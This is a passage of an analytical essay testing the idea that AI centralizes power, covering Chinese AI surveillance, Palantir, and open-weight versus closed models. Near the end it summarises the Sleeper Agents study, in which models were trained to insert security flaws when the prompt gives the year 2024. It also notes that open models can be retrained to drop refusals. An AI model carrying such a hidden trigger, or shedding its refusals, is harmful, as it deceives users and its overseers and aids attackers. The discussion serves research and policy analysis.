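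The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023), in an article that Addis Fortune reprinted, stressed that Hayek cared about the creation of information as much as its use. On that view, even a very powerful language model would fall short as a central planner. The model of headquarters and managers seems to give this point too little weight. An AI system that learns from prices needs people to keep producing them. If a government abolished the housing market, a model trained on past sales could still estimate a price for every apartment, but its estimates would gradually stop reflecting what people wanted. The government could recover some of the lost information by running experiments, as shopping sites do. Acemoglu also argued that markets themselves may stop being a decentralized way of using knowledge if a few large companies that collect everyone's information lead the development of AI.

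AI therefore seems likely to make larger organizations workable, but not a fully planned economy. A reader commenting on a Cosmos Institute essay similarly accepted the case against total planning but pointed out that it does not rule out a society far more centralized than today's.

Thiel had his own doubts about the planning argument. Eleven days after the date on his preface, he spoke at a meeting of the Mont Pelerin Society, which Hayek had founded. Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution asked him whether AI would overturn Hayek. According to the transcript, *China, Globalization, Capitalism, Silicon Valley, Political Correctness, and Exceptionalism* (Thiel and Robinson, 2020), Thiel thought the talk about AI was "somewhat exaggerated". He described a hybrid in which farmers sell their cabbages in the market while face recognition tracks people everywhere. That is a party-state without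 a planned economy, so the argument that AI is communist then rests mostly on surveillance.

### Watching a population

Watching a population used to require a large staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees for some 16 million inhabitants, not counting its informants. At that rate China would need almost eight million full-time secret police. Cameras alone do not remove the need for staff, because someone has to look at the images.

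Machine recognition removes most of that labor. Software converts each face into a list of numbers that is similar for any two pictures of the same person. It then compares the list with those in a database, so each camera produces a record of who passed and when. The police can search these records for one person's movements or for everyone who stood in a particular square, and each additional search takes almost no extra work.

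The searches also produce false matches. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 police contract in Heilongjiang Province for a system covering at least 30 million people. If such a system wrongly matched only one face in a million, each search of the full database would turn up about 30 innocent people. Officers have to check the results, and a careless police force may not. But a system doesn't have to be very accurate to frighten people out of protesting.

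Beraja and colleagues tested whether Chinese officials buy this technology to control unrest, and whether it works. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched these with government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019, which included about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and face-recognition companies, and followed each prefecture, the level of government below a province, over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the security agencies' AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the increase in unrest.

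A local economic boom, for example, might have driven both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists also looked at unrest they could attribute to the weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can affect whether a crowd gathers, but has no obvious connection with a police department's software budget. This method gave a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38. The larger figure is less reliable than it looks, because it depends partly on a random division of the data. Across 100 divisions the median was 0.24, which is close to the simpler estimate.

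Weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police had already built up more AI. This is better evidence that the technology reduced unrest than a simple comparison of places with more and less of it, since police buy it where they expect trouble. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no such difference, which suggests that the effect came from policing rather than from some general advantage of places that buy software. Agencies that bought more AI also hired fewer police afterward and moved toward skilled desk jobs, as one would expect if surveillance had become cheaper.

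The companies gained too. Two years after a first contract that followed local unrest, they were producing about 49 percent more software, including products for ordinary commercial customers. The paper's title refers to this cycle, in which spending on repression funds better AI, which then helps repression.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability comes mainly from AI. Their main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40 percent of the security contracts in Xinjiang, the region best known for mass surveillance. Their data also end before chatbots arrived. Schneier on Security's *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (2025) points to a newer report, *The Party's AI*, on how China extended its use of advanced AI for control between 2023 and 2025. The Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, warned in 2026 that AI could make huge Chinese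 databases of personal information much easier to search. If so, interpreting a person's whole file would take little work, as recognizing a face already does.

*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that AI's effects depend on a country's institutions, its civil society and how it adopts the technology, so autocracies do not automatically benefit. The protests against China's Covid restrictions in November 2022 partly support this. Crowds gathered in several of the most closely watched cities in the world, and the government dropped most of the restrictions soon afterward. But the police used phone data and face recognition to find people who had taken part, which probably made joining another protest more frightening.

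On balance, the surveillance argument is much stronger than the planning argument. But "communist" is an odd name for AI surveillance, since a military dictatorship or an elected government can buy the same cameras. Islamabad, the capital of Pakistan, already has a police network with AI face recognition, according to the Human Rights Foundation.

### What a government's liking proves

The Chinese Communist Party's love of AI, which Thiel has cited since 2018, proves little by itself because democratic governments want AI too. The purchasing records are better evidence because they show which agencies bought a particular kind of AI and what had just happened in their area. Even the cycle of state money and innovation is not unique to dictatorships. Beraja and colleagues compare it with DARPA, the American military research agency whose work led to the internet.

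In *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, Thiel roughly estimated that technology companies gave the Party perhaps an 80 percent chance of more control and a 20 percent chance of losing control, a risk that might be too high for the Party. He thought this explained why party functionaries had pushed aside Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, and other technology executives, though he said he was speculating. If he was right, the Party's liking for AI is better evidence of who holds the technology than of any political leaning in the technology itself.

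### Palantir and private power

Palantir, which Thiel co-founded, makes software that joins an organization's separate databases so that an analyst can search them together. In *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, the sociologists Gane and Burrows (2026) argue that Thiel's actions contradict his distinction between crypto and AI. He says he sympathizes with crypto, yet he backed OpenAI, built Palantir on AI and made a great deal of money from the technology he presents as the enemy of the sovereign individual. They conclude that the distinction works "less as analysis than as provocation".

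They mention a contract with Britain's National Health Service, at first worth £330 million and later reportedly as much as £500 million, and a $30 million deal to build ImmigrationOS, an AI-based platform for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In their view, such deals move public authority into privately owned systems, because agencies come to depend on the company's software and democratic oversight comes too late to change much.

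Even if Thiel is inconsistent, he may be right about AI, just as a cigarette manufacturer who says that smoking causes cancer is right. Palantir's success might even support his claim, since it suggests that governments will pay well for tools that combine their data. Gane and Burrows also caution that they are tracing affinities between ideas and institutions, without demonstrating that the ideas caused anything.

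Their point about ownership is a stronger objection to the word "communist". Palantir belongs to private shareholders and profits from the state. If AI concentrates power in companies like this, the result is centralized but close to the opposite of common ownership. Thiel's label draws attention to Beijing and away from a kind of concentration that he has helped to build.

His defenders can answer that a person can warn about a technology while wanting their own side to have it. In 1942 a physicist could believe that atomic bombs would give governments terrifying power and still want the United States to build one before Germany did. Thiel sees a contest of this kind with China. On The Hugh Hewitt Show he described a military, technological and economic rivalry that Americans had long understated. Someone who believes this can, without contradiction, sell software to the Pentagon and warn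 about what the same software does in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party.

This argument works for armies and spy agencies, but much less well for ImmigrationOS, which helps a government find people inside its own borders. Thiel's other argument, reported by Wired, is that well-conceived government investigations keep America safe. When Reddit users asked him about the National Security Agency's mass collection of data, he rejected the libertarian description of the agency as "big brother" and complained that it was collecting everything because it had no idea what it was doing. A precise search may well intrude on fewer people than indiscriminate collection, but it also makes the state better at finding whoever it is looking for, and a libertarian would want to know who chooses the targets. In a democracy, legislatures and courts are supposed to oversee that choice. Of Gane and Burrows's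 claims, Thiel therefore most needs to answer the one that this oversight comes too late.

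## The challenge from open-source AI

In Thiel's examples of centralized AI, from Google to the Chinese police, an organization keeps the system on machines it controls. Advocates of open-source AI reply that a developer can instead publish a model. Anyone can then download it, alter it and run it on their own computer, and no central body can watch how they use it or take it back. If they are right, AI can disperse power in much the way Thiel hoped crypto would.

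Advocates mostly seem to aim this argument at the large AI companies rather than at Thiel by name. Baker-Taylor (2024), summarizing her talk in *The Future of AI*, warns that a few companies could become "the arbiter of truth", without mentioning him. She was then chief operating officer of Venice, a chatbot service built on open models. Axios (2024) reported that Venice's founder, the crypto entrepreneur Erik Voorhees, compared the separation of AI and state to the separation of church and state. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion, argued for open-source AI on the ground that people don't know what is inside ChatGPT. The investor Balaji Srinivasan discussed a "polytheistic" future of many AIs in The Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects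 for AI Control*.

Voorhees and Srinivasan both come from crypto, and a commentary in Fortune (2025) likewise treated crypto and open-source AI as decentralizing technologies that America should embrace together. But crypto investors disagree about this. Dixon took a position close to Thiel's in *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet* (Conversations with Tyler). He expected AI to favor companies with a lot of data and capital, and hoped blockchains would counterbalance it.

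The programmer George Hotz, who blogs as geohot (2022), focused on compute, the chips and computing time a model needs, whereas Thiel was concerned with who holds the data. Hotz thought that data tends to become public while compute tends to stay private. He hoped people would own their AI personally, but thought the world's chances would be much better if individuals could also train the best models. Training a model takes far more compute than running one, so the case for open AI could hold for running models but not for training them.

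### Open weights and open source

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. If the developer publishes them, the model is called open-weight. Users can run it, train it further on their own examples and, if the license allows, share the result, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what data it was trained on. That requires open-source AI in the strict sense, which also comes with the code and the necessary information about the training data.

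Few developers go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the "data recipe" that the standard definition requires. One exception is a Swiss public consortium, which published the weights, data and training code of a national model. Most so-called open-source AI is therefore open-weight. Having the weights protects users against losing access to a model, but is much less help in understanding why it answers as it does.

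### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government gave people good reason to fear losing access to advanced AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind the government's testing framework disclaims any licensing requirement.

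The government had to give its order to only one company, but it could not have recalled weights that thousands of people had already saved. It could still ban future releases or stop American companies from hosting a model. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 but declined to impose one.

This partly supports Thiel, because closed AI gave the state a single point of control. But the state was the United States, and its power came from export law rather than from knowing a lot about its citizens. The episode also shows that a state's control over a model depends heavily on how the company distributes it.

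### Who can run a model

Memory is the first obstacle to running a model privately. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but users can round the weights to 4 bits, or half a byte, at some cost in accuracy. A model with 30 billion weights then needs

30 billion × 0.5 bytes = 15 gigabytes

A consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes can hold that with room left for the user's text. A trillion weights need 500 gigabytes. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on December 1, 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). It therefore needs about 550 gigabytes, or 18 of the largest consumer cards, which hold 32 gigabytes each. A small company could buy a suitable server, but few households would. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, according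 to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Smaller models are worse but still useful. Mozilla found that the best model that can run on a single server scored ten points below the overall leader on an index of general ability, and the best that can run on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below.

Many people therefore use open models through a hosting company. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. A host can read what its customers type and can refuse to serve them, unless it has designed its system to prevent this. Venice, another host, says that it does not store questions, but its users have to trust it. Relying on a host resembles leaving coins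 with a crypto exchange, except that a customer whose exchange fails may lose the coins, while a customer whose AI host shuts down can use the same model through another host.

### How far behind open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between each major open-weight release and the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a common index. Several flagship releases since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind. The leading open-weight model in early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind. The true gap is larger, because the leading labs have stronger unreleased models, including those that found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December.

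Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla used data on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete about half the time. It found that open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months. Task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so that lead meant they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. Task length for open models doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Raschka's figures since 2024 show no such steady narrowing.

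The gap between open and closed models may also be wider than it appears on public tests. In Amazon (2026), the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 percent on the coding test DeepSWE, ahead of Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses and kept out of the training of its open model, Ergo, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus 85.3. Developers can prepare for a well-known test more easily than for a private one, which may explain the reversal. Amazon is not neutral, however, since it chose the private tasks and Ergo beat every other open model on them.

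A lawyer who wants to keep client files private loses little by using an open model that is a few months behind the newest models. Cloutier and colleagues think the recent open models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. The lag matters more to someone whose opponent has the newest model, as may happen in hacking or war.

### Who can train one

Training AI models is far more concentrated than using them. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the final training run behind its early models cost under $6 million, which seemed to contradict such forecasts. But that figure excluded earlier research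 and experiments, and assumed that DeepSeek rented chips by the hour.

Spending on data centers is similarly concentrated. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Not all of that is for AI, and much of the AI hardware will run models rather than train them. Still, only a few organizations can produce a model like Ergo, and everyone else has to wait for them to give one away.

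Those organizations have their own reasons for doing so. Amazon says that its customers want to control their AI. It also sells the computing time people need to run a free model, and it optimized Ergo for its own chips. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi points to the interests behind open releases but notes that academic research depends on those releases. Companies can also change their minds. Mozilla mentions a major American lab that returned to open weights in the summer of 2026.

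If every developer stopped releasing open models, people could keep using the ones they had downloaded, but those models would fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already 93 days behind by December 3. With no new open release, the best open-weight model would be 458 days behind a year later. Developers therefore control only the supply of improvements.

Volunteers could in principle break this dependence by training a model together, but home internet connections are too slow for the ordinary method, in which chips combine their calculated changes to the weights after every step. For a model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes each, one set of changes is 144 gigabytes and would take more than three hours to upload at 100 megabits a second. Newer methods let each participant train a separate copy for many steps and then send a heavily compressed summary of what changed.

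The developers of Covenant-72B, a model of that size, used such a method with participants whom nobody had approved in advance, and a blockchain to coordinate them. In March 2026 they described it as the largest run of its kind. They trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. A common rule puts the computation needed for training at about six operations per weight per token, which gives

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

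By the same rule, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, took about 80 times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B. Most volunteers could not have joined Covenant-72B's training from home, because training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, or more than a terabyte for each full copy of the model. Covenant-72B is an achievement, and its developers' use of crypto to decentralize AI is awkward for Thiel, but it does not make frontier training possible for volunteers.

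In *Intelligence wants to be free*, Catalini argues that decentralized AI will win in a different form from the leading labs' products, just as Linux, a free operating system, won in the cloud rather than on the desktop. But the comparison can also support the opposite view, because although anyone may copy Linux, much of it runs in data centers owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### Why the best open models are Chinese

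Chinese companies give away the most capable open-weight models, which is odd if AI suits the Chinese Communist Party because it concentrates power. Foreigners use these models heavily. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

Companies have good commercial reasons for the releases. Webster notes that other start-ups learned from the attention DeepSeek won how an open release could help them attract investors and staff. Users of Alibaba's open models may also buy its cloud services. American limits on chip sales are another reason. A company short of chips struggles to serve customers while training its next model, but if it publishes the weights, others can run the model on their own chips.

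State policy may matter too. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for the world to "encourage open source and openness", and cheap Chinese models put pressure on American companies' prices. a16z, the investment firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, warns that whoever supplies such infrastructure can influence the norms built into it. But Webster cautions against reading too much into Xi's speech, in which Xi also demanded "security and controllability" and used a phrase about openness from 2017. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 probably surprised many officials. Commercial motives and chip shortages therefore seem to better explain how the releases began, while state policy helps explain why the government has let them continue.

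That permission has conditions. In July 2026 officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On October 16 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but would simplify licensing for open-source exports. It would exempt technology that is already public, as well as access through websites and apps, where the company keeps the model and can cut users off. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that the draft would ban exporting the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data.

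The releases have continued so far, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed the new registration within about a week (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). MiniMax's registration covers some models that it had not yet released, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026). *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a commentary in The Straits Times, described the draft as a sign that Beijing can stop the releases, even if it isn't doing so now.

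Webster also explains why the Party can tolerate open models at home. Dissidents could run one privately, but to reach many people they would have to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts. Developers also train some political discipline into the weights. A private model can therefore help someone think or write without the state seeing, but it doesn't give them a safe way to organize.

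A user outside China who runs such a model offline is largely independent of Beijing and American companies, which can't see the questions or switch off the model. The censorship remains because it is built into the model's weights, but the user may alter them. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of a DeepSeek model that it had further trained to answer questions the Chinese government censors.

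Retraining works best against a bias that someone has noticed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A user with only the weights would find it hard to rule out similar hidden behavior in a Chinese model, though the study does not show that Chinese developers have hidden any.

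### Open models in the hands of attackers

The same properties protect criminals. A company that runs a closed model can notice that a customer is planning a break-in and close the account. No company can monitor or cut off a person running a downloaded copy of an open model, and that person can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Since September, attackers had been combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and the agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The report is evidence that open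 models help attackers. It also shows that closing a model does not stop criminals from using it, because some buy access from resellers.

The technology investor David Siegel, in Fortune (2026), accepts that publishing a model differs from publishing a research paper, because the model is itself the capability that a paper would only describe. He still compares open AI to open science, where some results might help the wrong people, but governments monitor and make rules instead of classifying physics. He adds that closed models also leak. However, the United States does classify part of physics, the design of nuclear weapons, which weakens his comparison. Artzi, whose own research relies on open models, compares releasing a model openly to leaving a pistol on the table, and keeping it closed to locking the pistol in a cabinet. The lock is imperfect but still makes a difference, and a closed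 model has an owner whom a victim can hold liable.

A better argument for openness is that defenders have time to prepare. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model has the hacking ability that closed models had six to seven months earlier. Defenders with access to the newest closed models can use that time to find and repair flaws before everyone has a model that can find them. But a hospital with old software and no security staff may not manage this in six months, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released.
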